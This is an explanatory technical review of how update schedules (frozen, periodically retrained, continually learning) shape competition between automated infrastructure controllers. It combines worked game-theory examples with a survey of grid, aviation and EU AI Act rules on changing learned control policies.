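# Frozen, periodically updated and continually learning controllers: how update schedules shape competition between automated systems

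## What it means for a controller to be frozen, updated or learning

A controller is a system that reads measurements and chooses actions that affect equipment, a market or a network. Examples include a thermostat, software that sets the cooling valves in a hotel, and software that bids a battery into a power market. A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Some policies are frozen, meaning they don't change after engineers deploy them. Others are updated every few months, and a few learn continually from the controller's own recent data.

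The difference matters most when several controllers draw on the same limited resource. Simulations of learning agents competing for a scarce resource usually let every agent learn at once, but many controllers in power, water, traffic and buildings do not learn while in operation. Whether a simulated result applies to real equipment therefore depends on what role learning played in it.

### Two buildings on one feeder

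Suppose two office buildings share a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers. On hot afternoons, running both buildings' cooling at full power would pull the feeder's voltage below the permitted limit. *PowerGridworld* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulated a similar case, in which three buildings, each with cooling, solar panels and a battery, shared one connection point and suddenly lost solar output while demand was high. If each controller optimizes only for its own building, the shared voltage can fall below its limit.

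When both policies are fixed, each controller cools hard at the hour its engineers chose and otherwise reacts to room temperature. The same clash recurs every hot day, and neither policy changes in response. Fixed policies can still cause oscillations on the feeder. Some solar inverters follow a standard rule that sets reactive power (the component of alternating current that helps to hold voltage up) from the local voltage, and Pigott, Crozier and colleagues (2021) note in *GridLearn* that such rules can set off unintended oscillations. Two buildings that both cut load when the voltage drops and restore it when the voltage recovers could do so too, even if neither controller learns.

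The engineers of both buildings might instead retrain their policies every quarter. Building A's engineers would take three months of logs, which show building B cooling at four o'clock, and fit a new policy that moves A's cooling to two. If B's engineers did the same in the same week, the clash would move to two o'clock and stay there for three months, because both policies are frozen between retrainings.

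With hourly learning, A's move to two o'clock shows up in B's data the same day, and B's reply shows up in A's data soon after. This is called co-adaptation, which means that two or more controllers change their policies in response to one another over the same period. Co-adaptation also happens with quarterly updates, but slowly and in jumps.

A frozen controller has a policy that does not change in service. A periodically updated controller keeps its policy fixed between scheduled or approved changes, and a continually learning controller changes its policy in service from its own recent experience. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) formalizes this distinction. A policy maps the controller's summary of its history to probabilities over actions, and a learning rule maps the history to probabilities over policies. A controller is frozen when its learning rule has settled permanently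 on one policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) uses the same idea to define a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning.

These categories overlap, and one system can combine update schedules. Behdin and colleagues grant that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule; it usually differs from continual learning in that people outside the system decide when to retrain. *When to Retrain* (2026) compares models that stay static between full retrainings with models that also take a small step on every new observation, so describing a model as "retrained quarterly" leaves open whether it also changes between retrainings. European legislators also single out systems that continue to "learn" in service. In the text on AI Act Explorer, one purpose of monitoring after sale is to catch risks from these systems.

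### Feedback, memory and a change of rule

A frozen controller still responds to the world through feedback. A thermostat that switches the cooling on at 25 °C and off at 23 °C changes its behaviour all day, while its rule stays the same.

In-context adaptation is harder to tell from learning. The model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed, but its output changes because it receives a stored history of the interaction with each new observation. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as π_θ(a | o, C), the probability of action a given observation o and context C, with the weights θ constant. Online learning updates θ after new experience. Under Run and Ding's definition, the history must carry evidence about the task that improves later decisions. Memory alone is not enough, since even an ordinary industrial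 control loop accumulates past error. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats the absence of weight updates as the defining feature.

One hotel cooling system contains all of these at once. As Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe it, conventional valve loops get their tuning once, at commissioning. The learned valve controller designed to take over from them reads its last twenty steps of states, actions and rewards, which at five minutes a step is a memory of 100 minutes. Every night at two o'clock a learner makes up to 10,000 updates to a candidate policy, an evaluator scores it on held-out Sundays, and a successful candidate replaces the current one. That nightly swap sits right on the border between periodic updating and continual learning. (The controller has so far run only in "shadow" mode, on 104 units: the software logs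 its advice, and nothing executes it.)

The same system has a temperature forecaster that takes a learning step every five minutes. The valve policy does not use these forecasts in the current configuration, so saying that the hotel's software learns every five minutes would be true but would misleadingly suggest that the valve policy does too.

Each layer of a control system needs its own label because one layer can change while another stays the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live trial in two buildings where an agent, trained offline on logged data, recommended setpoints and the existing controllers tracked them. If a controller plans with a model of the building, replacing the model changes the policy, even if the planning code stays the same. *Adapting to Change* (2025) compares thermal models refreshed every one, two or three months and finds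 that monthly updates work best, with two-month updates close behind. The policy of a planner built on such a model would change at the same interval as the model.

### Four clocks

How fast a controller learns means little until one compares it with other speeds. Four matter.

The control step is the time between one action and the next, which is five minutes in the hotel and fifteen in the network that Pigott and colleagues simulated. The recovery time is how long the shared resource takes to return to normal after overuse. Feeder voltage recovers almost as soon as load falls, a building's store of cold takes hours to refill, and a reservoir may take a season. The other two intervals are the time between the controller's own updates and the time between its rivals' updates.

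If A learns hourly on the feeder with a fifteen-minute control step, and B's engineers retrain B quarterly, A takes four actions per update and updates nearly 2,200 times before B changes once. These rates suggest timescale separation, where one process changes so much more slowly than another that the fast one nearly settles between the slow one's changes. The update count overstates how far A can settle, and the number of times the feeder has been tight is a better measure, because the feeder is tight only on hot afternoons. A quarter has about ninety afternoons, perhaps thirty of them hot, so most of A's hourly updates contain no information about the contested hours.

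### Rewards, best responses and a small game

In reinforcement learning, a learner uses trial and error to adjust its policy so that it collects more of a score, called the reward, over time. In the three-building simulation, each controller's reward combined penalties for discomfort and energy use with a third of a large shared penalty for voltage outside the limits.

Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward r just received plus the estimated value of the best next action, discounted by γ: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]. Setting α to zero freezes the controller because its estimates no longer change.

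The policy a learner should settle on depends on what the other players do. A best response is a policy that earns a player the most when the others' policies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only its own policy.

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives an example that fits the feeder. Two customers each run a 5 kW appliance for ten hours. Power costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when only one appliance is running and $10 when both are, and each hour away from the preferred start costs $30 in inconvenience. If both start at the preferred time, each pays $500. If one moves by ten hours, the mover's cost is $550 ($250 for power and $300 in inconvenience) and the other's is $250. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, but the mover is $50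 worse off, so neither moves.

Both buildings could gain by taking turns. Suppose they face this choice every day, and each either alternates between the preferred slot and the later one or always takes the preferred slot. If two alternating buildings start on opposite days, the average daily costs at those prices are as follows (A's cost first).

| | B alternates | B always takes the preferred slot |
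|---|---|---|
| A alternates | $400, $400 | $525, $375 |
| A always takes the preferred slot | $375, $525 | $500, $500 |

Whatever B does, A pays less by always taking the preferred slot, and the same goes for B. Both therefore end up paying $500, the table's only Nash equilibrium, when both could have paid $400. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. The table also meets the stricter conditions in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection, being exploited, and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited ($400 against an average of $450). Greed or fear must also give each party a reason to defect, and here both do. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation is a property of policies rather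 than of single actions. The example supports this, because if both buildings simply move to the later slot, they clash there and pay $800 each.

A frozen policy can sustain cooperation, though, if it responds to what the other side does. Suppose A's frozen rule is to do today what B did yesterday, beginning with the preferred slot. Both buildings pay $500 a day if B always takes the preferred slot too, but they take turns and average $400 each if B alternates, starting with the later slot. Alternating is now B's best response. This is a Stackelberg outcome, the result when a leader commits first, anticipating the follower's best response. Perera and colleagues derive the general condition under which turn-taking between such copying rules is worthwhile. At these prices, it holds as long as tomorrow's costs count more than a fifth as much as today's.

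### Why a learning rival is a moving target

Suppose A always takes the preferred slot while B alternates, and A pays $375 a day. If B then switches to always taking the preferred slot, A's cost rises to $500 a day, although the feeder, the prices and A's policy have not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that other agents' updates can change an agent's expected return even when the agent and the objective environment stay static. An environment is called non-stationary when the same action in the same situation stops having the same consequences, and this affects a frozen controller as much as a learning one.

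A learning controller has the further problem that its best policy changes too. For example, A should alternate if B copies A's last choice, but should always take the preferred slot if B always does. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the usual name for this, the "moving target problem". Proofs that single-agent methods converge generally assume an environment that doesn't change, so most single-agent results fail once several agents learn concurrently, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017).

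How much this matters in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents ignoring each other's learning may fail to converge but often perform acceptably. Part of the explanation seems to be how closely the rewards link the agents. In a second experiment by Biagioni and colleagues, controllers for a building, a solar array and a vehicle-charging station trained together without trouble, which the researchers attributed to rewards that linked them only loosely. Letting only one agent learn at a time while the rest stay fixed removes this source of non-stationarity, as Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

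Behdin and colleagues list seasons, ageing hardware, changed goals and the effects of the controller's own actions as other sources of change. If a controller's results drift in service, the cause may be a rival that is learning or a fault such as a worn valve.

### Three tests for a reported dynamic

When a study reports that automated systems fight over a resource, take turns or push prices up, readers can work out what the result depends on by asking three questions.

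1. Does it need co-adaptation during training? Train one controller against partners that never change, and see whether the behaviour still appears.
2. Does it need learning after deployment? Freeze every policy, keep the system running, and see whether the behaviour persists.
3. Does it need both sides to learn? Freeze one side, let the other continue, and compare with the run in which both learn.

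On the feeder, the dynamics differ in how much learning they require. Fixed voltage rules can oscillate without any learning. The costly clash at the preferred hour doesn't require co-adaptation, since a single learner would reach it against a rival that never moves from that hour, and it persists after all the controllers stop learning. Turn-taking can arise between one learner and one frozen copying rule, and it also persists after the learner is frozen.

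The quarterly hopping from one hour to another, by contrast, happens when moving costs less than clashing. If inconvenience is valued at $10 an hour, moving costs $350 and a clash costs $500. Two policies retrained on last quarter's logs therefore both move, clash again, and both move back. If either building's policy is frozen, the hopping ends as soon as the other building moves to the free slot.

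Freezing the weights of a controller that adapts in context doesn't stop the adaptation, so the experimenter also has to reset or fix its memory. Q-learning agents usually take some random actions while they train. If the experimenter switches those off together with the learning, either change could explain a difference in behaviour. The frozen run also has to be longer than the timescale on which the resource changes. If it covers only one mild week on the feeder, neither building reaches the limit, and the run provides no evidence either way.

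## How often deployed infrastructure controllers are changed

Results from frozen policies apply to real equipment only if deployed controllers are frozen, or close to it. There seems to be no public census of how often infrastructure controllers' policies change, so the evidence consists of rules about changes, guidance to operators and scattered individual cases.

This evidence supports part of the premise. In power grids and aviation, most changes to important control software are separate events that somebody has to authorize. The rules largely leave the frequency of these changes to the operator.

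### What a grid company does before a change goes live

Some of the most detailed public rules come from the North American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's newest standard on configuration changes is *CIP-010-5*, which FERC approved in an order that took effect on 26 May 2026 (FERC, 2026). Companies have about two years to comply (the implementation plan's formula gives 1 July 2028), but they may switch earlier if they notify their regional authority.

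Until they switch, companies follow the older version, CIP-010-4, which relies on a baseline. The baseline is a written record of each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorize any change from the baseline and update the record within 30 days of making the change. NERC moved away from the fixed baseline because of virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers, called virtual machines. A virtual machine isn't tied to a particular server, so a baseline tied to one server describes it poorly.

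Suppose engineers at a large control centre want to install a new version of the software that decides which generators to call on. Under the new standard, if the change alters the behaviour of a cyber security control, they go through roughly these steps:

1. They record the proposed change, and someone with authority approves it.
2. They verify who supplied the software and that the copy they received is intact, provided the supplier offers a way to check.
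3. They test the change in an environment as close as possible to the live one, or in the live one in a way that limits harm. They write down the results and any differences between the two environments.
4. They check that the altered security controls still work. If a control has stopped working, they can correct the problem or reverse the change.
5. At least every 35 days, they look for unauthorized changes and investigate any they find.

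The testing and the 35-day checks apply only to systems in NERC's "high impact" category. Medium-impact systems still need the authorization and verification. NERC does not ask for a separate rollback plan, but it lists reversing a change among the outcomes a company can show an auditor.

A company could go through this process every week or once in ten years. The standard sets intervals for inspections, such as a vulnerability assessment every 15 months, but no minimum or maximum time between new policies.

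### What these rules leave open

The test in step 3 is meant to show that security controls still work after the change. The engineers don't have to show how the new dispatch software will behave alongside other companies' controllers. They presumably test its performance for their own reasons, but a test environment could meet the standard without including any rival controllers, let alone ones that learn. Approval under this standard is therefore weak evidence that anyone has looked for competitive dynamics.

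It is also unclear whether retraining counts as a change. NERC's examples of relevant changes include software updates, so new weights delivered that way would probably need authorization. A controller that adjusts its own weights in memory installs nothing and may leave every security control unchanged, so on a literal reading nobody would need to authorize that learning.

Even where the process applies, it need not be slow. NERC accepts records that authorize a system to make changes automatically, so a single approval could cover a long series of updates. In principle, the hotel cooling system's nightly policy swap could operate under such an approval.

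The standard also covers only the bulk grid, and it exempts companies whose systems all fall below the medium-impact category. It applies to local distribution companies only for particular equipment, such as automatic schemes that can cut 300 MW or more of demand. It does not cover office buildings or solar inverters on a local feeder.

Some devices within its scope can't be checked properly either. The new wording lets companies skip certain requirements, including the 35-day monitoring, if a system can't meet them. NERC gives the example of a firmware-based "black box" with few settings. FERC objected that companies could use this exception without telling anyone, and it ordered NERC to develop criteria, mandatory reporting and an annual anonymized summary. The summary should eventually show how companies use the exception, but it won't show how often their controllers change.

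None of these rules were written for learning controllers. *What could possibly go wrong?*, a post on the trade site Energy Central, points out that almost all of NERC's security standards predate the rise of generative AI and neither endorse nor prohibit AI. Outside the power grid, many industrial plants use IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. It also treats patches and controlled changes as security matters and leaves the operator to decide when a control policy needs replacing.

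### Guidance on learned models

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where learned models are used in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It sorts uses of AI by level, from sensors and valves up to business networks.

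Some modern local controllers, near the bottom of the control hierarchy, run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or help to maintain a safe state. "Pre-trained" means that the models were trained before installation, which fits the frozen or periodically updated categories. At the levels above, models mostly look for early signs of equipment failure and give recommendations to operators. The guidance mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no figures. It supports the idea that learning mostly happens outside the local controllers, but it doesn't show how common these models are.

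An operator who follows CISA's advice will have a periodically updated controller. CISA recommends updating and validating models "regularly", though the agencies don't specify an interval. It warns that models can drift, which means they become less accurate because the plant now produces data unlike their training data. A change in the production process can cause this. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to use test infrastructure before deployment where they can.

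The agencies also want a failsafe that returns control to traditional automation or to manual operation. Using it is another way to change a controller's policy, and it requires no training. If the failsafe in building A replaces the learned controller with an old timetable, building B then competes with a different policy, even though both the learned policy and the timetable are frozen.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes a similar division of labour in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), which covers decision-support tools that give operators recommendations during critical moments and machine learning that improves forecasts. If a retrained model predicts 500 MW more demand for the same hot afternoon, an unchanged dispatch rule will schedule more generation. Generators will see the grid operator behave differently even though the dispatch software's version number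 is the same.

There is little documentation of how often operators retrain such models. *Adapting to Change* compared thermal models for buildings and found that monthly updates worked best in its experiment, but operators may do something very different.

The case for frozen policies is strongest in aviation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published a concept paper on what it expects from companies that seek approval for machine learning. The paper's second issue mainly covers supervised learning (training on labelled examples), adds some objectives for unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later update. Because experience is limited, the agency will at first reject machine learning in the components with the highest safety demands and accept unsupervised learning only at a low level of criticality.

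The paper centres on "learning assurance". Applicants must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model works on data not used in training. This evidence applies to a particular trained model, so it would no longer describe the model in use if that model kept learning in flight. The agency's first guidance, from December 2021, covered only models trained offline and frozen at approval.

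EASA presents the concept paper as early guidance that will evolve, so it isn't a permanent ban on learning in service. It covers aircraft and air traffic systems, and water utilities and building owners face no comparable guidance.

### European law on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act is more permissive and allows high-risk systems to keep learning in service, subject to conditions. These systems include AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that only trims a hotel's energy bill is probably not a safety component, so many building controllers would fall outside these rules.

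Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A traffic controller could create such a loop by giving a side street very little green time. Drivers would start to avoid the street, the controller would record less traffic there, and it would learn to give the street even less green time.

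It is less clear whether the article covers co-adaptation. When the controllers of two buildings on one feeder are both learning, A's actions return to A as data through B's response. A provider could remove every feedback loop that appears when its system runs alone and still miss this one. The article does not explicitly require testing against a rival that is also learning.

The Act also requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. This is a change made after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical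 documentation.

In effect, a provider can seek approval for a range of future policies instead of a single policy. Competition makes that range difficult to specify. A provider can describe its learning rule in advance and can probably limit the settings the rule may choose. The controller's performance is harder to predict, because it depends partly on what other companies' controllers learn, just as building A's costs on the feeder depended on B's policy.

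These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, which include infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation.

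In general, a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly (systems for public authorities have a separate deadline). This gives owners of older controllers a reason to leave them unchanged. If they do, the Act may increase the number of frozen controllers in Europe for some years, even though it permits continual learning.

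### Traffic signals and cooling

Conventional traffic signals are nearly frozen controllers. They follow stored timing plans, such as one for the morning peak and another for the evening, which engineers rarely change. Traffic engineers in the United States commonly recommend retiming signals every three to five years, but cities with small budgets may well take longer.

Adaptive traffic signals are easy to mistake for learning controllers. SCOOT, a system that British researchers developed in the 1970s, uses road sensors to adjust the division of green time shortly before each change of lights and the length of the whole cycle every few minutes. The rule that makes these adjustments stays the same until engineers recalibrate or upgrade it, so SCOOT is a frozen controller with fast feedback. Because SCOOT's green times shift all day, a learning controller at the next junction might have trouble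 distinguishing it from a rival that learns.

With reinforcement learning for cooling, it is also easy to confuse how often a controller acts with how often it is updated. In 2018, DeepMind reported that its system for cooling Google's data centres read the sensors and chose new actions every five minutes, and that the local control system checked those actions before carrying them out. Five minutes was the control step, so we can't infer from it how often engineers replaced the model.

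Ali and colleagues' hotel system has a published interval of one night between policy updates, but its controller has never operated a valve. This is a reason for some caution in treating a nightly schedule in a technical paper as evidence of how often deployed controllers are updated.

### Market bidding

Automated bidding is the clearest exception to the generally slow pace of change. Australia's main electricity market sets a price every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Participants fix their price bands the day before and can then move quantities between bands until shortly before each interval. Battery owners use software to do this because a human trader could not keep up for long.

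Frequent bids alone don't show frequent learning, because frozen bidding software could also submit 288 different bids a day as forecasts change. But the obstacles to retraining are much lower than in a control centre or an aircraft. As long as bids comply with the market's rules, the owner can generally change the model behind them without outside approval, and a more accurate model earns more money straight away. Firms have little reason to publish their retraining schedules. They probably retrain every few days or weeks, but this is an inference from their incentives.

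The power sector may already combine controllers with very different update speeds. A bidding model that its owner retrains weekly could change dozens of times between two revisions of the dispatch rules it responds to. It would change about 150 times while a city left its traffic signal plans alone for three years.

### Shared vendors and release dates

Controllers with different owners may still be updated at the same time, because many run software from the same few vendors. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and it advises owners to negotiate control over when AI features are on or off. An owner without such a contract may receive a new control policy when the vendor releases it.

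IEEE Spectrum reported in early 2015 that the manufacturer Enphase had remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small solar inverters, belonging to thousands of households on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, in one day. The new settings let the inverters stay connected through larger grid disturbances.

NERC treats an update to a "parent image", the template from which a company's staff create virtual machines, as an example of a change that may need authorization. One approved edit to the template then carries over to every machine that staff create from it.

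Shared deadlines can have the same effect even when the vendors differ. If several owners retrain after each summer, or before the same market reform, their new policies go live within weeks of each other. How many competing controllers share a vendor or a release date is unknown. Studies that give every controller an independent update schedule make an assumption that at least the Oahu case contradicts.

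### Documented and inferred intervals

The table marks an entry as "documented" if a rule, guidance paper or published description supports it, and as "inferred" if it follows from incentives or from how the system works.

| Sector | What changes | How often | Who approves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk power grid, North America | Software and settings that affect security controls | No set interval | The grid company, under rules from NERC | Approval documented; frequency unknown |
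| Grid forecasting | Forecast models that feed operators' decisions | Perhaps every few months | The grid operator | Use documented by ERCOT; interval and approval inferred |
| Industrial plants | Pre-trained models in local controllers | "Regularly", with no number | The plant owner, often with the vendor | Advice documented by CISA; approval inferred; practice unknown |
| Aviation, Europe | Approved machine-learning models | Only when the developer submits a new version | EASA | Approval documented; interval inferred |
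| Conventional traffic signals | Timing plans | Every three to five years | The road authority | Rule of thumb; approval inferred |
| Adaptive traffic signals | Green times; separately, the rule that sets them | Green times every cycle; the rule only at recalibration or upgrade | The road authority | Green times documented; the rest inferred |
| Hotel cooling | Valve policy | Up to once a night, in shadow mode only | An automatic evaluator | Documented by Ali and colleagues |
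| Electricity bidding, Australia | Bids; separately, the model that produces them | Bids up to every five minutes; the model perhaps every few days or weeks | The bidding firm, within market rules | Bids documented; model interval and approval inferred |
| Home solar inverters | Responses to voltage and frequency | Irregularly; about 800,000 devices in one day in 2015 | The manufacturer and the grid company | One case documented; approval inferred |

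## Models of fast learners facing slow ones

Update speeds in infrastructure can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Game theorists and biologists have modelled contests over a shared resource between fast and slow learners, and in many of their models the slower side gets the larger share. Slowness alone is not enough, and a small game with two users shows what else matters.

### A game with two users

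Suppose two users draw q1 and q2 units a day from a shared supply, and each unit is worth 12 − q1 − q2 to whoever draws it. The users could be two pumps on one water main, where each extra unit either pump takes lowers the pressure for both. User 1 earns q1(12 − q1 − q2) a day, and user 2 earns q2(12 − q1 − q2).

With q2 fixed, user 1's earnings change at the rate 12 − 2q1 − q2 as q1 rises. Setting this rate to zero gives user 1's best response, q1 = (12 − q2)/2, and user 2's has the same form. Both users are at their best responses only when each draws 4. At this Nash equilibrium, a unit is worth 4 and each user earns 16.

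Both users could earn more by drawing less. If their total draw is Q, they earn Q(12 − Q) between them, which is highest at Q = 6, so drawing 3 each earns them 18 each. But the best response to a rival's 3 is 4.5, so each has an incentive to draw more, which makes the game a social dilemma.

Now suppose user 2's policy is frozen at the cooperative draw of 3 while user 1 learns. User 1 settles on a draw of 4.5, and each unit is then worth 4.5. User 1 earns 20.25 and user 2 earns 13.5.

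A different frozen policy shifts the advantage to the frozen user. If user 1 is frozen at q1, a learning rival settles at (12 − q1)/2, and user 1 earns q1(12 − q1)/2. User 1 earns the most, 18, at q1 = 6, where the rival draws 3 and earns 9, which is the Stackelberg outcome with user 1 as leader.

| Situation | Draws (users 1 and 2) | Earnings (users 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint | 3, 3 | 18, 18 |
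| Nash equilibrium | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| User 1 leads | 6, 3 | 18, 9 |
| User 1 learns, user 2 frozen at 3 | 4.5, 3 | 20.25, 13.5 |
| Both frozen at 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

A controller can become the leader by accident. An engineer who tunes a controller while nobody else uses the supply will choose a draw of 6, because q(12 − q) is highest there. If the engineer freezes that policy and a learning rival connects years later, the old controller is already the leader. The draw chosen in isolation exactly matches the leader's draw because the formula for a unit's value is a straight line, and other formulas would give somewhat different numbers. If engineers tune both controllers in isolation and freeze them, the total draw is 12 and neither user earns anything.

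### Two ways to learn slowly

Suppose instead that user 1 learns, but so slowly that user 2 settles on its best response between user 1's changes. User 1's final setting then depends on how it evaluates a new setting.

Suppose both users draw 4 and user 1 tries 5. While the rival is still at 4, a unit is worth 3 and user 1 earns 15, less than the 16 it earned before, so a learner that judges the change at once will return to 4. If user 1 stays at 5, the rival cuts back to 3.5, which raises the value of a unit to 3.5 and user 1's earnings to 17.5. A learner that waits for the rival to settle will therefore keep 5, go on to 6, find that 7 earns only 17.5, and stay at 6.

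Another slow learner might compute the best response to what its rival has been drawing. If it starts at 6 with the rival at 3, it moves to 4.5. The rival responds with 3.75, the slow learner moves to about 4.1, and both approach 4. Engineers do the same thing when they retrain building A's policy each quarter on logs of building B's behaviour, so their controller doesn't lead even though it is slow.

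The slopes that the two learners follow differ by one term. Once the rival has settled, the learner that ignores the rival's reaction follows the slope 6 − 1.5q1, which is zero at q1 = 4. But each extra unit that user 1 draws makes the rival draw half a unit less, which raises the value of each of user 1's units by 0.5. The learner that accounts for this reaction adds q1/2 to the slope, giving 6 − q1, which is zero at q1 = 6.

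Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2024), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, designed a learner that can learn the missing term without knowing the rival's payoffs. It shifts its setting slightly at random, holds the new setting while the rival adapts, and then adjusts according to what it earned. They tested it on a game of the same form, known as a Cournot duopoly, with 49 in place of 12. Against a gradient-following rival, which always moved in the direction that raised its own payoff, the learner reached 24.5 and the rival 12.25. They earned about 300 and 150, compared with about 267 each at the Nash equilibrium.

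A leader that waits for only part of the time its rival needs to adapt gets part of the advantage. In Loftin and colleagues' test, each update moved the rival a fifth of the remaining distance to its best response. The results below are for a leader that faces the same rival in the 12-unit game, tries small random changes and judges them after a fixed number of rival updates.

| Rival updates before judging | Leader's final draw | Leader earns | Rival earns |
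|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Leadership is therefore a matter of degree, and ten rival updates per trial work nearly as well as an unlimited number. Loftin and colleagues' proof requires longer holding times because the changes their learner tries shrink over time. Smaller changes have smaller effects, so even a slight error in the rival's position can hide them. For rivals whose payoffs curve strongly enough around the best response, the required holding time grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials.

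*Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, by Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, studies players that each follow their own gradient and differ only in learning rate. In the limit of a very large gap between the rates, the fast player has in effect always settled before the slow one moves, but the slow player still ignores how the fast one will react to its move. The stable end points then include the ordinary Nash equilibria. In games with several equilibria, the ratio of learning rates can change which one the players reach.

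Chasnov and colleagues also suggest that being slower seems to be an advantage, because unequal learning rates tend to bend the path in the slow player's favour. That depends on where the players start, since slowness helps when both start by demanding too much but hurts when both start with restraint. If both users start at 6, a fast user 2 drops to 3 almost at once and earns 9 at first, while slow user 1's earnings fall from 18 to 16 as it moves down to 4. If both start at 2, user 2 jumps to 5 and earns 25 at first, while user 1 earns only 10.

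### Update frequency and leadership

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that relative update frequency determines who leads. They study a decision-maker that trains a predictive model and a population of agents who adapt to it at a natural pace. The decision-maker chooses whether to update more slowly or more quickly than the agents.

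A spam filter is one example. If the provider leaves a filter in place for many months, spammers write emails that get past it, so the provider leads and the spammers follow. If the provider instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the provider becomes the follower, even though it learns faster. The clicks that a spammer counts at the end of the week then depend on the retrained filter, so the best emails are those that lead to the retrained filter most favourable to the spammer.

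Something similar has happened with ride-hailing prices. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm registered a shortage, then returned once fares had surged. The trick worked because the algorithm could respond far more quickly than the drivers could organize.

The spammers can lead because a weekly click count already includes the filter's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues build this into their definition of rational agents. They assume the agents are "no-regret" learners, whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. When the decision-maker is faster, they measure the result of each of the agents' choices after the decision-maker has responded. The learner that computes a best response to last quarter's logs does not meet this condition, so it can be slow and still fail to lead.

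The theorems also require that each side have a unique best response to anything the other does, and that the decision-maker know roughly how fast the agents adapt. When the decision-maker leads, its loss after the agents' response must form a single valley, so that local search can find the lowest point. Most of the results also let the number of fast updates per slow update grow without limit. One theorem shows that a fixed number can be enough if the agents improve by steady gradient steps and resume each time from where they left off. If they started from scratch after every change, the decision-maker's total extra loss would grow in proportion to time. The simulations used 100 or 200 fast updates per slow one.

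In the two-user game, user 2 earns 9 instead of 16 when it follows, but Zrnic and colleagues show that both sides can gain when the faster one follows. In one of their examples, a decision-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression, and agents can shift their data by up to B units to raise their predicted scores. With B = 2 and a true effect of size 1, the agents shift by the full 2 units if the decision-maker leads, which adds 0.4 to both the model's loss and the agents' scores. If the agents lead, they shift by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the retrained model put less weight on the data. The model's extra loss falls to 0.25 and the agents' gain rises to 0.5.

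The owner of a slow controller therefore can't tell whether a fast rival has an advantage or a disadvantage without knowing the payoffs. In the two-user game, each side would rather lead, so an owner who could choose an update schedule would pick a slow one. If both owners do that and hold 6, they earn nothing. Loftin and colleagues let two learners try both leading and following and keep whichever role gives the higher payoff, but they could not show that the learners always settle into fixed roles.

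### How large the gap has to be

Chasnov and colleagues' slow gradient learner misses the leader's position because its update leaves out the rival's reaction. This omission does no harm in a zero-sum game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses. Once the fast player has settled, it can't gain from a small further move, so such a move can't lower the slow player's payoff. The missing term is therefore zero, and the slow learner can reach the Stackelberg outcome without accounting for that reaction.

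Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, worked out how much faster one player must learn than the other in such games. Earlier work had covered equal learning rates and an infinitely large ratio between them. Fiez and Ratliff proved that each strict local Stackelberg point has a finite threshold ratio, above which learning that starts near the point converges to it. Any other kind of resting point becomes unstable once the ratio is large enough.

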